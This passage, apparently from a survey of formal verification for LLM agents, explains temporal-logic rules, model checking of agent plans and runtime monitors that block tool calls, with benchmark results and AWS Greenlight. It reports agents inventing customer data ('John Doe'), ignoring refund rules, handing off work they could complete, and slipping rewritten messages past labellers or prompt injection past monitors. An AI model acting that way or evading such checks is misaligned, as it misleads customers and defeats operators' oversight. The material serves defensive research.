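A correct formula also needs a second translation, from what happens in the system to the propositions in the formula. Part of this happens when the rule is written. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) uses the instruction "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." A translator that uses placeholders produces F(p1 and F p2). This has the right structure but can't be checked until p1 and p2 refer to something in the robot's software, where the bag is called `backpack` and the destination `loading_dock`.

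GinSign first picks the action for each placeholder in a formula, then picks objects of the right type for that action. When the formulas had to use the system's own names, 95.5 percent of its translations were logically equivalent to the reference. NL2TL got the structure right in 95 to 99 percent of cases, but only 46 to 60 percent of its formulas were right once they had to refer to the actual system. GinSign assigns every placeholder to something that exists in the system, so it would translate a requirement about an event the system never records into a formula about some other event.

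The rest of the translation happens while the agent runs, when a labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step. Simple code can label tool calls, but a rule against promising a refund before the identity check needs a labeller, such as another language model, that can recognise promises in free text.

As with the politeness classifier, the guarantee then covers only the labels. Suppose a model has a 98 percent chance of labelling each message correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it labels all the messages in a 50-message conversation correctly is only 36 percent. But many wrong labels are harmless, and others only cause false alarms. The table shows how each kind of error can affect the shop's two rules.

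| Labelling error | Identity rule | Logging rule |
|---|---|---|
| misses a refund | hides a violation | hides a violation |
| reports a refund that did not happen | false alarm | false alarm |
| misses an identity check | false alarm | no effect |
| reports a check that did not happen | hides a violation | no effect |
| misses a log entry | no effect | false alarm |
| reports an entry that does not exist | no effect | hides a violation |

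A cautious labeller therefore reports a refund when in doubt, but reports an identity check or a log entry only when it is sure. This causes some false alarms. It also stops working if one rule requires a proposition to be true and another restricts when it can be true. For example, if the shop adds a rule against checking customers' identity without a reason, an unreported check can hide a violation of that rule.

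If software enforces a rule perfectly on the labels, a real violation can occur only when a labeling error hides it. The probability of a violation in a conversation is therefore at most the probability of such an error. Using this bound requires measuring the error rate on real conversations, and that rate can change when the agent or its customers change.

Enforcement can make a missed promise more likely. Suppose the labeller misses 5 percent of promises, and the agent rewrites its message each time the software blocks it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 40 percent. Customers can also mislead a labeller that reads the whole conversation, for example by writing "my identity has already been confirmed". This fails if the software takes `verify` only from the identity tool's reply, but a promise exists only in the text, so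 the shop has no such record of it.

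## Model checking plans before execution

A mask can make a plan obey a formula if the plan is a single sequence of actions. But many plans branch, because the agent's next action depends on what a tool returns. A plan with ten two-way branches can run in up to 1,024 ways. Model checking searches all of them for a violation of the formula before the agent acts.

### The product construction

The procedure has five steps:

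1. Turn the plan into a transition system, which is a set of states with moves between them. Each state records which step of the plan comes next.
2. Describe the environment in the same way, including every result that the tools can return.
3. Negate the rule and build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break it.
4. Combine all three into a single transition system, the product. Each product state consists of a position in the plan, a state of the environment and a state of the automaton.
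5. Search the product for a path on which the automaton accepts. Such a path is a counterexample. If there is none, every run of the modelled plan obeys the rule.

For finite plans, swapping the accepting and rejecting states of the four-state automaton from the section on decoding gives the automaton for the negated refund rule. This automaton accepts in state 2, where a refund still lacks its log entry, and in state 3, where the rule is already broken. NuSMV, a widely used model checker, works with infinite traces, so the plan's last state repeats forever and the checker searches for a path into a loop that keeps visiting an accepting state.

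Suppose a language model writes this plan for a refund request:

1. Look up the order.
2. Check the customer's identity. If the tool confirms it, go to step 3. If the tool rejects it, go to step 5. If the tool doesn't respond, go to step 3.
3. Pay the refund.
4. Write the log entry.
5. Tell the customer the outcome.

The environment model allows all three results of the identity check, and the proposition `verify` becomes true only if the tool confirms the customer's identity.

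| Identity check | Steps carried out | Automaton states | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1 | holds |
| rejected | 1, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | holds |
| no response | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | broken |

The plan has six positions, counting its end, and the automaton has four states. This makes 24 combinations, of which the plan can reach 12. The search can stop as soon as it reaches state 3, and the counterexample is "look up the order, get no response from the identity tool, pay the refund".

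If the environment model left out the case of no response, the third path would not exist and the checker would report that the rule holds. If the model also allowed the log entry to fail, the checker would find a second counterexample, in which the agent verifies the customer and pays the refund but never logs it.

### Translating the plan

Language models usually write plans in ordinary language, which has to be translated before a model checker can use it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 do the translation, turning each fact into a true-or-false variable and using a counter to keep the actions in order. An action changed the facts only if its preconditions held. The plan was checked against the formula F goal, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal.

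NuSMV can check a plan by bounded model checking. It builds a logical formula that is true for exactly those paths of a given length that violate the specification, and a solver searches for such a path. A plan with a fixed number of steps needs only a limited search.

The test used a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, and covered only whether each plan was valid. Ramani and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with the models' own direct judgements. The accuracy figures exclude translations with errors that prevented a verdict, but the last column of the table includes them as failures. All figures are percentages.

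| Method | No verdict | Accuracy where there was a verdict | Correct verdicts among all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o and NuSMV | 34.6 | 52.1 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5 and NuSMV | 6.9 | 95.9 | 89.3 |

Using the checker made the results worse for both models, and with GPT-5 it took about three times as long. Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification offers guarantees that a direct judgement lacks, but the guarantee covers only the translation. They report that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The rule can also be too weak, because if the counter advances even when an action's preconditions fail, a plan with an impossible step can pass as long as the goal doesn't depend on that step.

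Some agents don't need this translation because their developers already define the workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts such graphs from four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen, and combines them with a deterministic automaton for each temporal rule. The checker then works on the graph the agent will follow. The check doesn't cover what happens inside a step where the language model can choose its own actions.

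### Repairing a plan

A counterexample shows where the plan goes wrong, so software can send the counterexample to the language model and ask for a new plan. For the refund plan, the model could change step 2 so that the agent goes to step 5 when the identity tool doesn't respond. The checker then searches the new plan. This loop needs a limit on attempts and a rule that the plan must complete its task. Otherwise the model could delete steps 3 and 4, and the plan would pass because it never pays a refund. The rule G(verify → F refund) would prevent this. If the model also deleted the identity check, `verify` would never be true and the plan would satisfy even this rule, so the shop would also have to require the agent to call the identity tool.

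*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) checks and revises language-model plans for people who don't know temporal logic. GPT-4 writes a plan, uses templates to extract rules from the user's request, and shows the rules in plain English for the user to confirm. It also translates the plan for the model checkers PRISM and Storm. If the plan breaks any rules, GPT-4 gets a list of them and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

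Users can set how strict each rule is. A plan fails if it breaks a hard rule but passes with a warning if it breaks a soft one. The software chooses at random which rules to check and is less likely to choose softer ones, so a plan can also break a soft rule without a warning.

Confirming the rules in English doesn't guarantee that the formulas are right. One template turns "don't brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed" into G(not brown U mix). The operator G requires the until-formula to hold at every step, including the step when the meatballs are browned. The formula therefore rejects a plan that mixes the ingredients and then browns the meatballs, which it would accept without the G.

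Rules may also be possible to satisfy even when repeated repairs fail. In one of VeriPlan's scenarios, a counsellor has to take three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. After several failed attempts, the counsellor relaxes the rule about taking one person at a time, which came from the hospital's safety protocol. But the original rules can be satisfied in seven trips if one relative comes back to the waiting room along the way, as in the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. A model checker could find this solution if it were given a model of all permitted moves and the claim that the family can never reach the other room, because the counterexample it returned would be a valid plan.

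Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 participants, who each used four versions of the system in two scenarios. Participants rated the full version significantly higher than a plain language model for perceived performance (p = 0.001), usefulness (p = 0.03) and satisfaction (p = 0.01), but not for ease of use. In the version where users couldn't correct the extracted rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. The ratings don't measure how often the plans obeyed the rules.

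### Verified plans with enforcement

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write its plan in a small programming language, so the plan needs no translation from English. It checks the plan with Dafny, a program verifier, instead of a model checker. At each point in the plan, a formula describes all the values the variables could have, and a solver checks whether the rules hold for all of them. The verifier can therefore check a condition such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old" without trying every possible age.

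Each tool has a contract that states which inputs the tool accepts and what it guarantees about its results. Soteria checks that every call respects its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through the plan obeys all the rules.

In one example, an airline requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a booking, that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The language model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. During verification, Dafny keeps a log of the calls along each path. On the path that cancels, the log contains no check for flown flights, so the plan fails. The planner then gets an error message that identifies the broken rule and can retry up to eight times.

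The rules can also refer to the data in each call. One rule requires the agent to check for flown flights on the same reservation it cancels, whereas the shop's proposition `verify` doesn't record whose identity the agent checked. Another requires the refund amount to be derived from an earlier lookup of the reservation. This excludes invented amounts but would still allow a refund of twice the ticket price, because that amount is derived from the price in the lookup.

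A language model then carries out the plan and by default may deviate from it, so Soteria also has a monitor that blocks any call that would break a rule. He et al. added the components one at a time on 50 airline tasks. In the table, success is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
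|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44 | 13 | 32 | 27 |
| With verification | 46 | 10 | 32 | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans | 50 | 12 | 38 | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60 | 0 | 62 | 0 |

Verifying the plan prevented only a few violations, because the proof covers only the plan, not what the model does with it. The monitor prevented the rest. Soteria's strict mode allows only the actions in the plan, but it can also block harmless requests, such as looking up a second reservation.

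The full system had no violations on 207 tasks with four models. This follows largely from its design, because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The gains in completed tasks are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88.0 percent of the airline tasks and 90.4 percent of a set of retail tasks, compared with 56.0 and 46.5 percent with the best alternative. Part of the reason is that the plan specifies when to act. Without it, Opus often collected all the information needed to change a retail order, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. On a third set of tasks, involving files and documents, Soteria raised Opus's success rate from 11.6 to 18.6 percent. But if violations are ignored, Opus completed 30.2 percent of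 these tasks without any safeguards, so the rules also prevented it from completing some of them.

The advantage is less certain for weaker models. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria succeeded on an average of 50.8 percent of tasks and AgentSpec, which only monitors the agent, succeeded on 48.0 percent, but the confidence intervals overlap.

He and colleagues wrote and checked 98 rules in total, spending a few hours on each benchmark. With Opus, an airline task cost an average of $0.80 with safeguards and $0.32 without them. Median planning time per conversation turn ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model.

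### Training on the checker's results

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used a model checker to train Llama 2 7B. They asked it for instructions for driving tasks, such as turning right at a traffic light. Llama then rewrote its instructions using a fixed list of observations and actions, and a program turned them into an automaton that controls the car. The model checker, NuSMV, checked the product of this automaton and a model of the traffic against 15 rules.

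One counterexample shows an error that a human reader could easily miss. The instructions tell the car to check for traffic from the left, then for pedestrians on the right, and then turn. While the car waits for a pedestrian, the light can turn red and another car can approach from the left. The instructions don't include a second check for traffic, so the car turns in front of the other car.

Yang and colleagues sampled several sets of instructions from the model for each task and compared them in pairs, preferring the set that satisfied more rules. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred outputs more probable, to train the model on about 3,000 of these pairs rather than on the counterexamples themselves. The share of rules that the model's instructions satisfied rose from 60 to about 90 percent, and it also increased on tasks not in the training data.

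The number of satisfied rules is an imperfect measure of good driving. Only three of the 15 rules require the car to move, so a car that always stands still would satisfy at least 12 of them, or 80 percent. The controllers the paper describes do turn, so training didn't produce this extreme case. But the score gives a rule about pedestrians the same weight as a rule about setting off at a green light. The evaluation also used the same rules as training, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to follow other traffic rules.

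After a successful repair, the checker has proved that one plan obeys the rules in the modelled environment. The language model itself hasn't changed, so its next plan may contain the same mistake. Training the model makes mistakes less frequent in future plans but doesn't prove that any particular plan obeys the rules. A developer who wants a guarantee for each plan must still check each one after training, although a better-trained model should need fewer repairs.

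### When the environment model is wrong

Yang and colleagues prove that a verified controller also obeys the rules in the real system if the environment model includes every change that can happen there. If the model leaves one out, the guarantee does not hold. Their check also assumes that the car's actions always succeed.

An engineer can include every conceivable change, even ones that never happen. A plan that passes is then safe in more situations, but the checker may reject good plans because of impossible events, and the search takes longer. Testing in a simulator can reveal changes the engineer left out. Yang and colleagues ran their controllers in the driving simulator Carla. For each of the five rules they report, a larger share of runs obeyed the rule after training, which agrees with the checker's results.

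The researchers also compared how accurately a vision model detects objects in the simulator and in real photographs. They found similar accuracy and concluded that the formal guarantee carries over to real driving. This conclusion is too strong, because similar accuracy can mean that the model makes errors about as often in both settings. If the model misses a pedestrian, the car can hit them even though the controller follows its verified instructions.

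Soteria depends on its tool contracts in the same way. If the contract states that a cancellation always succeeds, the verifier never checks the case where one fails. The monitor compares each result with the contract and stops the run if they differ, but by then the tool has already acted.

### The size of the product

The maximum number of states in the product is the number of plan states times the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. Yang and colleagues use ten true-or-false propositions about traffic, which have 1,024 possible combinations. With a five-step plan and a four-state automaton, the product has at most 20,480 states, which is easy for a model checker. With 30 propositions, the maximum would be about 21 billion. Several agents acting at once multiply the number further, because their steps can occur in many different orders.

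Model checkers reduce this problem by representing large sets of states as formulas. Engineers can also split the plan. Soteria's planner can call sub-plans that the verifier has already checked, such as one for cancellations, and the verifier then uses the sub-plan's contract instead of examining its steps again. With sub-plans, the median plan had 8 states instead of 11. Within the permitted attempts, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3 to 48.5 percent.

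*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) proposes a similar division of the agent's whole architecture, with separate LTL rules for its memory, its tool calls and the points where a human must approve an action. Checking the parts separately keeps each search small, but the results apply to the whole agent only if each part behaves as the others assume. The evidence that this works in practice is weak. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Dantas and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high.

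### Agents without a complete plan

Checking a plan in advance requires the whole plan. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, and most of these need a predefined, finite workflow. An agent that researches a question or repairs a program usually decides on its next action only after reading the last result, so there is no complete plan to check in advance.

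Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, although an ordinary model checker can handle a finite loop such as "ask for the order number again until it is valid". A planner can instead set a limit, such as three attempts, and write out each attempt separately, but this makes the plan longer.

In conversations, Soteria writes and verifies a new plan after each message from the customer. Each proof covers only the actions in that plan. It can't show that a valid plan exists for the rest of the conversation, for example if the customer next asks for a second refund.

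## Enforcing temporal rules on an agent's actions

When an agent has no complete plan, software can still check each tool call just before the tool runs. This requires a runtime monitor that sits between the agent and its tools and can block calls. For each call, the monitor does the following:

1. It intercepts the call and turns it into an event with the tool's name and arguments.
2. It labels the event by working out which propositions the call would make true.
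3. It works out what state the rule would be in after the call, either by moving an automaton forward or by giving a solver the list of earlier calls with the new one added.
4. It derives a verdict from this state.
5. It responds by releasing the call, blocking it with an explanation, asking a human or ending the run.
6. If the tool runs, it records the result, such as whether the identity check succeeded.

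If the agent requests a refund before the identity check, the monitor blocks the call because the refund would take the shop's automaton to state 3, "rule broken". The automaton must then stay in state 0, because no refund took place. If it moved to state 3, it could never leave, and the monitor would block every later call, including the identity check. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempted actions from completed ones for this reason. An audit log can keep the attempt, while the automaton that decides on the next call follows only completed actions. Resetting the automaton after each blocked call would not work, because it could erase the record of an identity check that had already succeeded.

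### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A finished trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. While a run continues, later events can change the answer, so monitors often use four verdicts. A verdict is permanent if every possible continuation leads to it. Otherwise it is provisional, and gives the result if the run ended now. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use these verdicts in a monitor called ContrAgent. For the shop's two rules, they are:

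| Events so far | Identity rule | Logging rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| greet | provisionally satisfied | provisionally satisfied | provisionally satisfied |
| greet, verify | permanently satisfied | provisionally satisfied | provisionally satisfied |
| greet, verify, refund | permanently satisfied | provisionally violated | provisionally violated |
| greet, verify, refund, log | permanently satisfied | provisionally satisfied | provisionally satisfied |
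| greet, refund | permanently violated | provisionally violated | permanently violated |

The logging rule never gets a permanent verdict, because another refund can always create a new duty to log, and another log entry can always fulfil it. A program can determine the verdict from the automaton's current state. A violation is permanent in a dead state, from which no accepting state is reachable, and satisfaction is permanent if every reachable state is accepting.

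ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. It therefore never blocks a call because of the logging rule, but it reports a failure if the run ends with an unlogged refund. Xiao and colleagues prove that for safety properties, checking during the run and replaying the finished trace find the same violations, but only the check at the end can find violations of the logging rule.

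### What blocking can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor limited to watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety properties. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as the starting point for its own monitor. The logging rule illustrates this limit on enforcement. After "verify, refund", the monitor cannot predict whether the agent will write the log entry. If it halts the run now, the refund stays unlogged, so the halt itself causes the violation. If it waits, the agent may never write the entry. The monitor could prevent unlogged refunds by blocking every refund, but this would also block the ones that the agent would have logged.

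Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones, and showed that these can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For the logging rule, such a monitor could hold each refund until the agent requests the log entry and then release both. Every refund issued would then be logged, if the logging tool works. But the customer would not get the money if the agent never requested the entry. And if the agent needed the refund's transaction number to write the entry, it would wait for the refund while the monitor waited for the entry.

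Alternatively, the monitor could write the entry itself, since the refund call contains the amount and the order number. This works only for actions the monitor can perform. If the rule required the agent to explain a rejected refund in terms the customer can understand, the monitor would need a language model of its own.

A monitor can also treat the end of the run as an action to block. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that rejects the agent's final call, `done`, while any duty is open. This replaces "the agent eventually logs the refund" with "the agent never finishes with an unlogged refund", which is a safety property. As with a mask on the end of a plan, the agent may make other calls instead of writing the entry. No monitor can block a crash or stop a customer from closing the chat window.

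### What the monitor has to remember

A rule that depends only on the current call needs no memory. In AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, each rule has a trigger, a condition on the current context and a response. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states that typical rules in such languages check the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. One flag is enough to enforce the shop's identity rule, but not to check that the agent verified the right person.

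*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps a trace of the inputs and outputs of all earlier tool calls. Under one of its rules, the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the order's owner by email. Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula. When the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the formula with that call added.

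Agent-C can also query the shop's database. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card wanted a refund to a PayPal account. The shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt but still tried to send the refund to the PayPal account. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

VIGIL also uses a solver. It monitors agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from other developers. In Li and colleagues' example from driving software, one skill estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects in a video. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it. In a recorded run, the agent skipped this step and validated only the final result, which passed. No single call was wrong, so the monitor has to track which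 file each validation applied to. When a rule and the trace contradict each other, the solver also returns a set of facts that cannot all be true, which identify the events responsible.

ContrAgent avoids running a solver while the agent acts by compiling each rule into an automaton and storing numbers, such as how many refunds the agent has paid, outside it. The automaton receives only the true-or-false result of a test, such as whether the count is still at most three. Xiao and colleagues report that these checks were orders of magnitude faster per call than those of the systems they compared, which included language models acting as judges.

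Each ContrAgent rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee from the agent. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that the shop's policy service supplies valid limits. If the service fails permanently, ContrAgent still blocks the refund call but attributes the failure to the environment, so an operator knows to repair the service rather than the agent.

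### After a blocked call

A blocked agent has to find another way to complete its task, so Agent-C makes the model generate the call again. With open-weight models, it checks the call while the model is still writing it, goes back to the tool name or argument that caused the problem, and makes the model less likely to choose the same tokens again. Providers of closed models don't expose the necessary token probabilities, so for those models Agent-C samples the whole call again. Only the version for open-weight models depends on control over tokens, although Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C itself as dependent on it. Retries are limited, and if the model reaches the limit, Agent-C can keep its guarantee only by withholding the call.

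MENTOR also suggests what to do next, because Anand and colleagues found that agents without this advice can keep repeating a blocked call. It represents the task as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result. MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps fulfil an open duty. The agent may make any safe call, even one that isn't progressing.

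In one example, an agent books a business trip. It must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seats left. The agent first tries to book without checking the distance, so MENTOR blocks the call and recommends the check. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed, but the agent then requests business class without an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks this call too, and a solver finds arguments for it that the rules would allow.

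The prompt shield adds the advice as text to the tool's reply, so it works with any model. The token shield also masks the tokens of unsafe calls and raises the probabilities of calls that make progress, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. In both versions, a language model translates the task and some tool replies into propositions, so translation errors can weaken the guarantee. On three benchmarks covering eight kinds of workflow, small open-weight models with MENTOR followed the rules more often than proprietary models without it.

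All these monitors intervene only when the agent proposes a forbidden call. ProbGuard, from 2025, uses a learned model of the agent to estimate the risk of a future violation and intervenes when the risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose that in past runs, the agent failed to log 40 percent of refunds after the logging tool had timed out twice. If the tool times out twice in the current run, a predictive monitor with a 30 percent threshold would intervene before the next refund, while an automaton would still report that the rule is provisionally satisfied. A lower threshold catches more violations but also interrupts more runs that would have gone well. The estimate is less reliable in rare situations, because the learned model has little data on them.

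### Measured compliance and detection

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, which has a second language model judge the agent's output. The table shows percentages. Conformance measures how well the agents followed the rules, and utility is the share of tasks they completed without breaking a rule.

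| Measure | No monitor | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, average of open-weight models | 37.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 100 |
| Utility, Qwen3-32B in the shop | 25.5 | 9.6 | 37.4 | 53.3 |

Among closed models, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. As with Soteria, a perfect score follows from the design, so the gains in utility are more informative. Utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, so these agents often found a permitted way to finish the task. DynaGuard made Qwen3-32B follow the rules, but the model completed far fewer tasks.

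In tests on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. The solver decides exactly whether the recorded facts satisfy the formal rules, so the errors must come from elsewhere, such as translating written instructions into rules or raw tool calls into events. On 216 further runs with published skills, VIGIL found 34 violations that the researchers confirmed. One came from a combination of NVIDIA's skills that was prone to contradictions, a defect the company acknowledged.

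Kekatos and colleagues tested how well formal monitors detect attacks in existing recordings. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and time limits. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending files to outsiders. They used an existing monitoring program, MonPoly, to check the rules on two sets of recordings. One was STAC, a collection of attacks spread over several tool calls. The other was a set of GPT-4o runs on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other content can divert an agent.

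| Recordings | Runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |

The rules raise too many false alarms to be used for automatic blocking. If one run in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be real. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because bank customers often want to transfer money. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5 percent of successful attacks and 11.1 percent of harmless runs.

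These results provide little evidence about temporal logic, because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The condition "unless somebody approved it earlier" is therefore never true, so the monitor flags every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a keyword list would give the same verdicts. The choice of monitoring program made no difference either, since two other programs flagged the same 347 STAC attacks.

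A rule can prevent harm only if it fires in time. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7 percent. The researchers only replayed recordings, so they could not observe what an agent would have done after a block.

### Safe success and the "verifier tax"

A monitor that blocks everything prevents all violations, so researchers also need to measure whether the agent finishes its work. The safe success rate counts only the tasks that the agent completes correctly and without any violation:

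safe success rate = (1/n) · Σ successᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ)

For each of the n tasks, successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed it and violationᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 20 of those 60 has a success rate of 60 percent and a safe success rate of 40 percent.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this rate on τ-bench for two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the monitored version, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action and then checked the action against the rules. They report that the verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely. They call the extra conversation and computation the verifier tax.

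Dantas and colleagues list this result among their review's main findings and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes. But in the table, safe success was just as rare without the verifier. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
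| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe success stayed the same or rose slightly with the verifier, so it did not turn safe successes into failures. The models completed few tasks in any case. Among monitored runs without tool errors, agents succeeded in 18.7 percent of those with a rejection and 21.3 percent of those without one, a small difference.

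The 94 percent figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, and counts proposed calls rather than tasks. It also probably leaves out most cases of invented customer data, which made up most of the violations in that setting, because the verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for customer data. In one run without the verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. The verifier would have approved this call.

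The effect on token use is clearer. The monitored agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agents without a verifier, partly because of a separate planning step that the simpler agents lacked.

The study's results differ from Kamath and colleagues' on the same benchmark, but the gap exists even before any monitor intervenes. Kamath and colleagues measure utility as a safe success rate, which reached 53.3 percent for Qwen3-32B in the shop and 75.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Without a monitor, Qwen3-32B safely completed 25.5 percent of the shop's tasks, while the two models in the verifier study completed 0 and 2.6 percent. The studies used different models and defined violations differently.

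Sah and colleagues used a prompted language model as the monitor, which can overlook violations. Their system also accepted the last proposal after three rejections, although this happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of monitored runs. Agent-C instead uses a solver to check calls against rules that include the customer's data. Its rule about orders would stop an agent that had looked up an invented customer, unless that customer happened to own the order.

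Other experiments suggest that agents can recover from a block. Soteria's monitor increased the share of tasks completed without a violation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated medical evacuation and supply missions, four in five runs with a blocked action still reached a permitted outcome. The verifier study is therefore good evidence that weak agents remain weak when another copy of the same model checks them, but not that blocking in general prevents safe completion. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one unreplicated study.

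### AWS Greenlight

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of a commercial monitor, Greenlight, in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight blocks agents from any tool or network destination the customer has not allowed. A language model drafts further rules from the customer's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. The customer's employees approve each rule and can first see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

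Before an agent is deployed, Greenlight uses logical proof to look for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. During a run, it also uses logical proof to check each tool call against the approved rules. Greenlight enforces the rules in AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to their tools, or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both are outside the agent's program, so the agent cannot change the rules.

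In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claims that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about misinterpretation is too strong, because Greenlight would enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly as a correct one. Another AWS executive, Shawn Bice, is more careful in UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, where he describes checking all combinations of actions "within a specified model". This would be a formal model of the agent's permissions and possible actions, not the language model that chooses among them.

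Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1 percent per step leaves only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (36.8 percent if errors are independent). But Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule. An agent that books a permitted flight on the wrong day, for example, may not break any.

AWS's older policy language, Cedar, can't express the order of calls. It evaluates each request on its own, regardless of what happened before (InfoQ, 2026). Cedar would therefore treat a refund request the same before and after the identity check, unless the application included the result of the check in the request. A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists prerequisites, the order of tool calls, rate limits and cumulative effects among the policies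 that Dogwood can express.

The shop could therefore write its identity rule in Dogwood and enforce it in AgentCore. Greenlight's announcements do not specify whether it drafts its rules in Dogwood or whether its pre-deployment proofs cover temporal conditions.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

A monitor can prevent violations only if every action with consequences passes through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation. Ferrando proves that blocking works under this assumption and three others:

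- The monitor handles actions one at a time, so each check uses the true history.
- It rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejected action, or one that the monitor fails to check, never takes effect.

The proof is by induction. The empty history breaks no safety rule, and the monitor releases an action only if the extended history also breaks none, so no released action can cause the first violation.

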